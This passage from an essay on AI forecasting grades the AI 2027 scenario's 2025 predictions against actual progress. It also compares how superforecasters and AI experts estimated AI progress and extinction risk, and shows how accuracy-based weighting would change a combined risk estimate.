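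Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, in a similar way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, so the score depends partly on the method. The scenario was too cautious in places. Todd points out that it projected $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

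*AI 2027* is close to a pure inside view, so its record could help to set a weight if there were an outside view to compare it with. Actual progress was 75% of the scenario's pace. If a reference class had predicted half the scenario's pace, an equal weighting would have been exactly right. If it had predicted a quarter, the best weight on the scenario would have been two thirds. These reference-class forecasts are hypothetical. Setting a weight would require a real one, made in advance for the same quantities, and many more pairs of forecasts to find a weight that works on average.

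### From groups to views, and from progress to catastrophe

The AI results don't establish that the inside view did better, because superforecasters and AI experts can each use both views. Superforecasters study the details of each question as well as base rates, and an AI researcher can extend a trend line without thinking about causes. The two groups also spent months exchanging arguments in the 2022 tournament. Researchers therefore can't use a weight for experts against superforecasters as a weight on inside views against outside views. To measure the latter, they would have to ask some people to forecast only from a reference class and others only from a causal model, keep the two groups apart, and score both on the same questions.

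Skill also didn't carry over well from one subject to another. Superforecasters earned their name on political questions, and by Todd's account they were among the worst at forecasting AI progress. Questions about catastrophe are even less like the political ones, and a person can be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

Even if skill did carry over, the 2022 results would change the combined risk estimate less than one might expect. The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The average is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% if the experts get 74% of the weight, and 3.0% if they get 98%. Weighting individuals by accuracy would make even less difference, because participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. That lack of a relationship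 doesn't show whether the typical estimate is right, and scores on ordinary questions have limited value for judging forecasts of rare events.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If the two groups start with equal weights, a yes would raise the experts' weight to 90%, but a no would raise the superforecasters' weight only to 52%.
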